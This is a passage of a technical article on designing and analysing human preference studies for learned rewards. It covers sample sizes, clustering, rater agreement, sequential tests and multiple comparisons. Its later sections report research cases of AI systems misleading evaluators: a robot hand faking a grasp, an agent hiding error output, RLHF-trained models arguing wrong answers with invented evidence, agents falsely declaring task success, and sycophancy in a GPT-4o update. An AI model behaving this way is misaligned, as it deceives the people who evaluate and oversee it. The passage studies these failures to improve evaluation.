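Separating skips into "no difference" and "can't tell" also reduces the uncertainty. With a single skip button, A's rate could be from 23% to 83%. If the 50 "no difference" answers count as half wins, only the 10 "can't tell" answers remain unresolved, and the range narrows to 48–58%.

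## How many comparisons, raters and training runs

Suppose raters prefer policy A in 12 of 20 decided comparisons, a preference rate of 60%. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. If raters prefer A in 120 of 200, the rate is the same, but equally good policies would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. Researchers can calculate in advance how many comparisons they need, but the usual calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is seldom true in studies of learned rewards.

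### Comparisons needed to detect a preference

Let p be the rate at which raters would choose A if they could judge an unlimited number of pairs, and n the number of decided comparisons. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects "no preference" when the observed rate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If there is no preference, the standard error is 0.5/√n. If p is above 50%, the observed rate instead varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 - p)/n). It passes the cut-off 80% of the time (the usual target, called 80% power) when p lies 0.84 of these standard errors above the cut-off:

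p - 0.5 = 1.96 × 0.5/√n + 0.84 × √(p(1 - p)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 - p))) / (p - 0.5)]²

For p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194.

| True preference rate | Decided comparisons needed | Comparisons to collect if raters skip 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | about 1,119 |
| 60% | 194 | about 277 |
| 65% | 85 | about 121 |
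| 70% | 47 | about 67 |
| 75% | 29 | about 41 |

Halving a win rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of decided votes needed to detect it. In the nine-reward experiment, one of the two best trained models had an expected win rate of 51% against the other, which would take almost 20,000 decided votes to detect directly.

Teams can easily forget, when planning, that raters skip some comparisons. If a team collects 194 comparisons and raters skip 30% of them, 136 are left, and the chance of detecting a true rate of 60% falls from 80% to about 65%.

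### Comparisons that share a run, a rater or a scene

The formula assumes that, once p is known, the result of one comparison doesn't help predict the next. Comparisons that share a rater, a pair of videos or a training run break this assumption. A rater who likes fast robots will repeatedly favour the faster policy. If five people watch the same two videos, one lucky grasp can win all five votes. And a policy that got a good training seed may win in every scene and with every rater.

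The design effect measures how much information this costs. If comparisons come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between two results from the same group, then

design effect = 1 + (m - 1) × r

and the effective number of comparisons is the actual number divided by the design effect. With r = 0, belonging to the same group makes no difference. With r = 1, every comparison in a group has the same winner, so the whole group counts as one.

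A team that trains four policies on one reward and compares each with the same opponent in 50 scenes has 200 comparisons. If r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 200 comparisons give as much information as about 34 independent ones. The margin of error grows from ±7 points to ±17. If the team has to estimate the spread between runs from the four runs themselves, using the t distribution widens the margin further, to ±27.

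Near a preference rate of 50%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the true rates of different runs have a standard deviation of 16 points. The table shows other values for the same 200 comparisons.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation between runs | Design effect | Effective comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 points | 1.49 | 134 |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 3.45 | 58 |
| 0.10 | 16 points | 5.90 | 34 |
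| 0.20 | 22 points | 10.80 | 19 |

With four runs, more comparisons per run can't raise the effective number to 194. As m grows, the effective number approaches the number of runs divided by r, which is 4 / 0.1 = 40 here. With 50 comparisons per run, the team would need 23 runs to reach 194.

### Which unit supports which claim

The right thing to add depends on what the researchers want to claim.

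| Claim | What the study needs more of |
|---|---|
| These raters prefer policy A to policy B | Scenes and attempts |
| People in general prefer policy A to policy B | Raters |
| Reward A produces better policies than reward B | Training runs with each reward |
| One way of learning rewards works better than another | Rewards fitted to fresh sets of human choices, each with its own training runs |

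A company choosing which of two finished robots to sell can ignore the last two rows, because it will ship the chosen robot's exact policy, even if a lucky seed made that policy good. Those rows matter to researchers who recommend a reward to others, who will use it to train their own policies. The nine-reward experiment had one training run per reward, so its votes support only claims like those in the first two rows.

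The last row is the most demanding. A learned reward depends on which clips people judged and on the random initialization of the reward model, so retraining policies on one fixed reward still gives a sample size of one for the method.

### A design with several runs and raters

Suppose a team wants to compare two rewards. It trains eight policies on each and randomly pairs them across rewards, which gives eight run pairs. Both policies in a run pair attempt the same 25 scenes, for a total of 200 matched pairs of trajectories. Two of ten raters judge each matched pair, for a total of 400 judgements. Every rater judges five matched pairs from each run pair.

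The matched pairs are nested within the run pairs, because each video belongs to one run. The raters are not nested this way, because each one judged videos from more than one run pair. If one rater had judged only the first run pair and another only the second, nobody could tell whether an unusual result came from the rater or the run.

If the sources of variation act independently, the variance of the overall preference rate is

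V(run)/8 + V(rater)/10 + V(pair)/200 + V(rest)/400

where V(run) is the variance between run pairs, V(rater) between raters, V(pair) between matched pairs, and V(rest) is whatever remains. Suppose these make up 10%, 4%, 30% and 56% of the total variance of a single judgement, which is 0.25 when the rate is near 50%. The team could then spend extra effort in several ways:

| Design | Standard error |
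|---|---|
| As described | 7.0 points |
| Twice as many judgements of the same videos | 6.8 points |
| Twice as many raters, same number of judgements | 6.6 points |
| Twice as many run pairs, same number of judgements | 5.7 points |

The percentages are invented, and adding raters would help most in a study where training is very consistent and raters often disagree. But doubling the number of judgements, though easiest, usually helps least. Sixteen run pairs require 32 training runs, which is easy for a small simulated robot. The Gran Turismo agent takes ten days per run, so 32 runs would occupy one set of equipment for most of a year.

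### Calculating the uncertainty

One way to get an honest interval from such a design is a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw eight run pairs at random from the eight, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw ten raters from the ten in the same way.
3. Weight each judgement by how often its run pair and its rater came up. If the run pair came up twice and the rater three times, the judgement counts six times.
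4. Calculate the preference rate.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

A bootstrap that draws single judgements would break up the groups and give an interval that is much too narrow. Even a bootstrap that correctly draws whole groups usually gives too narrow an interval when there are few raters or runs. Three raters can be resampled in only 10 different combinations, and four runs in 35, so the interval can't reflect raters or runs much unlike the ones in the study.

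The alternative is a mixed-effects model. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate adjustment for each run pair, rater and matched pair:

P(reward A's policy wins) = σ(μ + run + rater + pair)

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and μ is the average advantage of reward A. The model assumes that each kind of adjustment follows a bell curve around zero, and estimates how wide each curve is. The researchers then test whether μ differs from zero.

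A mixed-effects model works well when some raters did more comparisons than others, and it can include a term for the side of the screen. Its estimates of the spread also help in planning the next study. But with only a few runs, it may estimate the spread between them as zero by chance, and then it treats the comparisons as independent. A simple check is to calculate the preference rate for each of the eight run pairs. If reward A wins in all eight, the sign test gives p = 0.008 without any model.

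### Agreement between raters

Two raters who choose at random between A and B will agree half the time, so raw agreement flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each choose A in 60% of pairs and agree on 70% of all pairs. By chance, they would both choose A in 36% of pairs and both choose B in 16%, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is (0.70 - 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

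Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement:

α = 1 - observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It works with any number of raters, even if each judged only some of the pairs. In studies with a tie option, it can also treat a win and a tie as closer together than a win and a loss.

Both statistics can fall when one policy is much better, even if raters agree as often as before. If each rater chooses A in 80% of pairs and they still agree on 70%, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa drops to 0.06, although the raters now favour A more strongly. Researchers should therefore report the raw agreement and the preference rate beside kappa, and should not judge a study by a low kappa alone.

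Low agreement can mean several things for the preference rate:

- The policies are hard to tell apart. Raters are close to guessing, the rate is near 50%, and the disagreement is part of the finding.
- Raters want different things. If half of them always choose the fast robot and half always choose the careful one, the rate is also 50%, but nobody is indifferent.
- Raters make mistakes, because the videos are poor or the work is dull.

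Showing some pairs to the same rater twice helps to distinguish disagreement caused by different tastes from disagreement caused by guessing. Raters with firm preferences will repeat their choices, while raters who are guessing often won't. If raters are guessing, a few pairs with an obvious winner show whether the policies are too similar to tell apart or the raters are unreliable.

Mistakes that have nothing to do with which policy is which pull the rate towards 50% without changing who is ahead. If careful raters would choose A in 70% of pairs, and actual raters click the wrong answer 20% of the time, A's rate becomes

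0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62%

The number of decided comparisons needed then rises from 47 to 134. Two such raters would agree 68% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.32, but their combined votes could still reliably identify the better policy.

### Three human checks from 2026

Recent papers often add a small human comparison to a larger set of automatic tests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* has one of the better documented examples, which compares a 7-billion-parameter language model before and after training. It used 150 prompts, drawn equally from three benchmarks, and three unpaid raters recruited internally. The counts below are from the trained model's side.

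| Rater | Wins | Ties | Losses | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 84% |
| 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 83% |
| 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 85% |
| Majority | 76 | 61 | 13 | 85% |

For rater 1, a sign test on 77 wins and 15 losses gives a p-value far below one in a million. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* describes the human evaluation as too small to be statistically powered, but 150 prompts were plenty to detect this difference with these raters. The evaluation is limited because it compares only one trained policy with the untrained model. It therefore shows that training helped, but not that this reward beats another. The researchers also trained copies of the model on rival rewards, but tested those only on automatic benchmarks.

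They also give no agreement statistic. The three rows have similar totals, but the raters may have chosen different winners on the same prompts.

Four language models judged the same 150 pairs, each in both orders. They called ties in 23% to 27% of cases, compared with 34% to 47% for the people. A team that used an automatic judge's tie rate to plan a human study would therefore collect too few comparisons.

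The check in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* is much smaller. It used 30 prompts, and the only rater was an author, who judged text accuracy and visual quality separately. The protocol doesn't mention hiding which method produced each image. Even with no ties, a method would have to win 21 of the 30 comparisons to reach significance, and the study would have 80% power only for a true win rate of about 75%. Because there was only one rater, readers can't measure agreement between raters or separate the method's quality from that author's taste.

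In *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on a learned reward to train a video world model, which predicts what a camera would see if a robot carried out given actions. In a blinded study, raters compared its videos side by side with those of three other models, in anonymised order and with a tie option. None of the test cases were used to train the reward. Raters preferred the new model overall in 66.7%, 62.0% and 59.3% of comparisons against the three models respectively, with ties in 10.0%, 12.7% and 14.0%.

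Wu and colleagues say that several raters labelled each sample, but give neither the number of raters nor the number of samples. All 15 win and tie percentages they report fit 150 judgements per opponent. If there were 150, the closest contest had 89 wins, 21 ties and 40 losses. The p-value for the difference between wins and losses would then be about 0.00002, assuming the judgements were independent.

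The 150 comparisons probably weren't independent. They could be 50 video pairs with three raters each. In the worst case, where all three raters always agreed, the design effect would be 3 and the p-value about 0.01. The preference for these videos would still be statistically significant, but the calculation doesn't cover differences between raters or between training runs. Readers wouldn't have to guess if the paper had included the two missing numbers.

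### Stopping early

Collecting the full number of comparisons is wasteful when one policy is clearly ahead after 30. But checking the results as they come in and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 makes false positives more likely. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of declaring a difference between two equal policies is about 19%, not 5%. Adding comparisons because the first batch fell just short of significance also raises the false positive rate.

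Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results as they accumulate. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed one called STEP for comparing the success rates of two robot policies. They note that robot researchers typically run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because somebody has to reset the scene each time.

The evaluator fixes the acceptable false-positive rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each trial of both policies, the evaluator looks up the two success counts in a precomputed table to see whether to conclude that the new policy is better, conclude that the old one is better, or continue. STEP divides the false-positive rate equally among the steps. With a rate of 5% and at most 50 trials per policy, each step may add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a false positive. To build the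 table, an optimiser marks as many pairs of success counts as possible as stopping points while staying within this limit for every success rate that two equal policies might share.

Snyder and colleagues applied the test to completed sets of trials to see when it would have stopped. The first three rows are for physical robots, with a false-positive rate of 5%, and the others are for simulations, with a rate of 1%.

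| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy or condition | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel folding, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Spill cleaning, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Spoon on towel | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
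| Stacking cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

In the towel test, STEP could have stopped after 19 of the 50 trials per policy, so the other 31 were unnecessary. Allowing a larger maximum adds few trials. With up to 500 permitted, STEP would have stopped at 23. The "up to 32%" saving in the paper's abstract is relative to other sequential tests, not to running every planned trial. For stacking cubes, the better of the two rival tests needed 329 trials.

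The other benefit of such a procedure, as the carrot test shows, is that it can end without a verdict. A conventional test would need almost 500 trials per policy to detect a difference between 68% and 76% with 80% power, so 100 were unlikely to be enough.

STEP assumes that the starting conditions of each trial are drawn independently. The towel trials used each of five starting layouts ten times and compared two checkpoints from one training run. The early stop therefore supports a claim about those two checkpoints, but a broader claim would need more layouts or training runs.

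*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, combines this kind of statistical care with blind, randomised trials in simulation and on real robots. It compares robot policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The policies with multitask pretraining succeeded more often and needed less data to learn complex new tasks.

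### A sequential test for preferences

STEP needs a success or failure from each policy, whereas a preference study has one choice per pair. A simple test for that case keeps a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2 whenever raters choose A and by 0.8 whenever they choose B. If the score reaches 40, the team concludes that raters prefer A. If raters have no preference, the two multipliers average 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A second score with the multipliers swapped tests for a preference for B, so the total false-positive rate stays within 5% however often the team checks the results.

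If A's true rate is 70%, the bet reaches 40 after about 61 decided comparisons on average. A team that had planned for a rate of 60% would have collected 194 comparisons. If the true rate is 60%, the average is about 183, but many studies would need well over 194, so the team needs to budget for more.

The team can check the results early and still keep the key closed until all the choices are in if software holds the key and reports only "continue" or "stop". That way, nobody who recruits raters, runs robots or excludes faulty clips knows which policy is ahead. The team must also use independent results in the test. If 50 votes come from one lucky training run, the bet will grow quickly even if the reward used in that run is no better than the other.

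### Testing several rewards at once

Every extra test is another chance for a false positive. Wu and colleagues compared their model with three others on four questions, which makes 12 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 - 0.95¹², or 46%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Snyder and colleagues' simulations follow the same logic, testing each of three tasks at 1% to keep the chance of any false positive within 3%. Holm's method gives the same protection and can detect more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false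 positives among the differences declared significant, which is often enough for choosing which rewards to study further.

Suppose a team tests five new rewards against a baseline:

| Reward | p-value | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.011 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.020 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| D | 0.045 | Yes | No | No | No |
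| E | 0.240 | No | No | No | No |

Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of comparisons a study needs. To detect a true rate of 60% in each of five tests, the team needs 289 decided comparisons per test with a Bonferroni correction, instead of 194 without it. Comparing nine rewards with one another takes 36 tests, each needing about 405 comparisons. The team can avoid most of this increase by naming one main test in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

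None of these methods helps if all five comparisons used the same baseline policy and that policy got a bad training seed. The agents trained on the new rewards would all beat it, and all five p-values would be small because of the baseline's seed rather than the new rewards.

The winning reward's preference rate will also tend to be too high. If eight rewards are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each gets 194 decided comparisons, the best of them will score about 55% on average by luck alone. The team should therefore test the winning reward again, with new training runs and new comparisons, and report the rate from that second test.

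## When raters prefer behaviour that fails the request

More comparisons, raters and training runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if most raters make the same mistake about what they are watching or like something that the person who set the task didn't want.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to raters to be holding it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

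Those raters were training the reward, but raters in a blind test of the finished hand would probably have been fooled too if they watched through the same camera. Suppose one hand fakes the grasp convincingly every time, and another really grasps the object in half its attempts and visibly misses in the rest. Raters would call a tie when the second hand succeeds and prefer the fake when it misses. If a tie counts as half a win, the hand that never grasps anything would get a preference rate of 75%.

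### Choosing by what is visible

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when raters see only part of each attempt. They assume that a rater guesses what probably happened and chooses by the expected result:

P(A chosen) = σ(β × (g_A - g_B))

Here g is the total reward the rater expects after seeing the recording, β describes how consistently the rater chooses, and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve.

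In their example, a rater compares two attempts by an assistant to install graphics software by typing commands. Both fail with an error, but in one the assistant redirects the error messages so that the user never sees them. Suppose a working installation is worth 4 to the user and a failed one 0. A rater who sees the clean log and thinks it 75% likely that the installation worked expects a value of 3 from that attempt, and 0 from the one with the visible error. With β = 1, the rater picks the attempt that hid its error 95% of the time, although both are worth 0.

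A reward fitted to such choices measures how good an attempt looks. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that is best under this reward but not truly best must do at least one of two things. It makes raters overestimate its results more than they would overestimate the best policy's (deceptive inflation), or it gives up some real performance to make a better impression (overjustification). Neither requires an intention to deceive, because training favours whatever earns the higher reward. New raters in a blind evaluation will favour the same behaviour if they are given the same view.

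### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on rewards learned from human judgements. The models are old and small, with 7 billion parameters, but the study is unusual because the researchers knew which outputs were correct. There were two tasks:

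- Questions about a long passage, from a dataset called QuALITY. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Several people without a time limit had established the correct answers.
- Programming problems, from a dataset called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output, and a problem had 34 of them on average.

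For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and another on one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The substitute reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

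The evaluation was careful. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. All had passed a training round that removed careless raters, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. Each task used 250 questions. An output counted as approved if the rater gave it more than a 50% chance of being correct.

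| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

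Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" reported in the abstract are percentage points, from the first and third rows. In relative terms, false approvals rose by about 60% in both.

After the agent was trained on the first reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the raters in the three cases, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Raters didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the agent's training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

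When answering questions, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. The earlier models also invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and their arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but raters easily rejected it because its clear layout made the error easy to see.

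As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the flaws in those rewards caused the problem.

### From single answers to pairs

Raters in this study judged one output at a time, so the study doesn't provide a preference rate. But its false approval rates allow a rough estimate for pairs in which both outputs are wrong, if we assume that a rater judges each output separately and prefers the one they approve of. With the first reward, the rater would approve only the trained model's answer in 0.651 × 0.590 = 38% of these pairs and only the earlier model's in 0.349 × 0.410 = 14%. The trained model would therefore win 73% of the pairs in which the rater has a preference. For programs, the figure is 69%.

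Seeing the outputs side by side might help in some cases. If the two models choose different answers to a question, the rater knows that one must be wrong and can look for the passage that settles it. But each question has only two options, so two models that are both wrong have chosen the same answer, and neither argument reveals that the other is wrong. With programs, a rater can run both on the same input and investigate any difference in the results.

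### The dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and challenged its findings. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and may explain a large part of the results.

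The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the software cut them to fewer than 500 during training, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward was calculated from the question, the options and the argument, without the passage, so it couldn't be used to check the answer either. Training could therefore improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded. The limit for programming problems was less severe and cut off about 30% of the descriptions.

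Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the Arena reward, full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. This time accuracy rose with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it didn't fall during training as it had in their rerun of the original setup. The missing text matters a lot, but the newer model or the reasoning may explain part of the difference. They tested only one of the three cases and collected no new human ratings.

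Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often truncates texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward to imitate judges who don't have time to check a long article. They now call the setup a model organism, meaning an example created for study. They still consider the deception unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended. Their claim in 2024 was stronger: they contrasted their "standard, innocuous practices" with studies that induced deception on purpose.

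The critique seriously weakens the paper as evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it has less effect on the paper's findings about raters. Regardless of how the models came to be misleading, blinded and motivated raters approved more of their wrong outputs, and a team that saw only the approval rates would have concluded that all three models had improved.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a different task. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

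### Agents that report success

Agents that operate computers often leave a record that looks better than the result. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested web agents on sites that the researchers had interfered with. In one task, an agent requested a return, received a forged success message, and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents ended at least 99% of such runs by declaring completion. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs that ended this way had failed, so a rater who trusted the declaration would have been wrong more often than right.

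People who watch the whole run also miss failures. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an expert's review of 30 agent runs that human annotators had labelled as successes in the AgentRewardBench dataset. The expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs, the 95% interval for the share of such errors is 12% to 46%. This is a share of approved runs, so it can't be compared directly with Wen and colleagues' false approvals, which are a share of wrong outputs.

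### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the cases so far, raters didn't know that the agent had failed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT users could read in full the answers they liked. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

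OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

Before the launch, the automatic tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. None of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the model.

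The release finished on 25 April. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The favourable results came from A/B tests, whereas the rest of this field uses side-by-side comparisons, in which each rater sees both versions. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares averages such as the share of thumbs-up clicks or how often people return. This can detect effects that build over days of use, but people may return often to a model that flatters them. A side-by-side comparison controls for the prompt and the person but usually covers a single exchange, in which a little flattery may seem harmless.

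In its A/B tests, OpenAI recorded side-by-side preferences as well as clicks and usage, but it published no figures for any of them. Readers therefore can't tell whether people preferred the new model in direct comparisons, or by how much. Thumbs-up clicks were both a training signal and a test result, which made the evaluation partly circular.

OpenAI said it would include sycophancy tests in its launch process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models before launch.

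This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it does not include the data needed to check it. But it is a rare description of a model that people liked and its developer then withdrew because of its behaviour. The update clearly failed to do what OpenAI intended, because the company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. The users' intent is less clear. Someone can enjoy being told that a business plan is brilliant even if they asked because they wanted to know whether it would work.

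### What a choice between two clips expresses

A rater who sees everything and makes no mistake can still answer a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. The Bradley-Terry model, as researchers normally apply it to clips, assumes that people choose by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people choose by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

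regret = V(start) - (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given state.

They illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car drives towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. The numbers below are invented.

| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
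|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | -100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | -5 | -5 | 0 | 0 |

Partial return favours the first clip because nothing bad has happened yet. Regret favours the second, as most people probably would.

To see which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a grid, in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. They analysed 1,812 choices by 50 people, after excluding "can't tell" answers and participants who had misunderstood the game. Treating each choice as a coin toss gives an average penalty of 0.69. Partial return reduced this to 0.62 and regret to 0.57, so regret fits better, though both rules leave much unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the van that ended up in a better position relative to where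 it started.

Regret and total reward rank two attempts identically if both start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no luck, because V(start) is then the same for both and V(end) is zero. This is a good reason to show raters matched pairs of complete attempts. If a video stops at a time limit, the two measures can disagree again, and one rater may judge the progress so far while another judges where the robot was heading.

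Luck can also lead raters to prefer the wrong behaviour. Knox and colleagues' proof includes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is the right decision. A rater who judges outcomes will prefer the safe action whenever the gamble loses, while a rater who judges decisions will still prefer the gamble. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be a mistake, but the first rater's choices would stay the same, so we can't tell from them whether an agent should gamble.

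A robot might gamble by taking a shortcut along the edge of a ditch. If the video shows it getting through, some raters will reward the fast arrival and others will mark down the risk. Researchers should say whether they want raters to judge the outcome or the risk taken. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or the design of the form can push people towards either rule, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines that idea.

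### When raters split 60 to 40

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a robot that passes close to rocks and arrives early, and 40 prefer one that keeps its distance. All of them saw the whole drive and understood the risks, so neither group is mistaken. The faster robot does what 60 raters wanted and fails the other 40, so it would be wrong to read its 60% preference rate as 60% alignment with human intent.

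Whose intent counts depends on who set the task. If the robot belongs to one person, that person's answer decides which behaviour is better, and an owner who pays for repairs may well side with the minority. A robot for the general public has no single owner, so the result depends on whom the researchers recruit, and a panel with more cautious people could reverse it.

The rate also gives each person's preference equal weight, however much they care. If each of the 60 gains one unit of satisfaction from the faster robot, and each of the 40 loses three, choosing the majority's favourite gains 60 units and loses 120. Researchers would have to ask people how strongly they feel, and even then it isn't obvious how to weigh one person's convenience against another's fear.

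OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Letting users choose is often better than finding the most popular compromise, as long as one user's choice doesn't endanger others. If a single policy has to serve everybody, someone has to decide how to treat the minority, however large the sample is.

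A 60-40 split may also involve no firm preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people asked to rate a routine answer or a greeting may not have a real opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, identical content received ratings across the whole scale, though part of this spread could come from people using the scale differently. Showing raters the same pair twice can expose a lack of firm preferences. If each person has a 60% chance of picking the faster robot each time, only about 52% will repeat their choice.

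### What better evidence can repair

A second camera, or a marker that shows depth, would expose the hand that only appears to grasp. For agents that work with software, the full log would contain the command that hid the error messages, but raters would still have to find it, and thousands of lines can hide a failure as effectively as an omission. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that clutters its output with needless detail to make a good impression.

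Logs also contain the agent's own account of what it did, and judges may trust that account over the evidence on screen. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the task required a particular command, which never appeared in the terminal. Several AI judges still accepted the run because of the agent's narration, while the human label was a failure. Even a complete log can be misleading. The forged success message in the web experiment, for example, would appear in the log as an ordinary success.

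More time should help when raters can see the evidence but can't get through it. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, and Wen and colleagues' raters had three. Allowing 15 minutes for each of the 500 answers from one before-and-after comparison would raise the total rating time from 25 hours to 125. Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits, so it's unknown how many false approvals they would have prevented. Extra time is less useful if raters spend it on the wrong checks, as the students did when they wrote more tests that the faulty programs passed.

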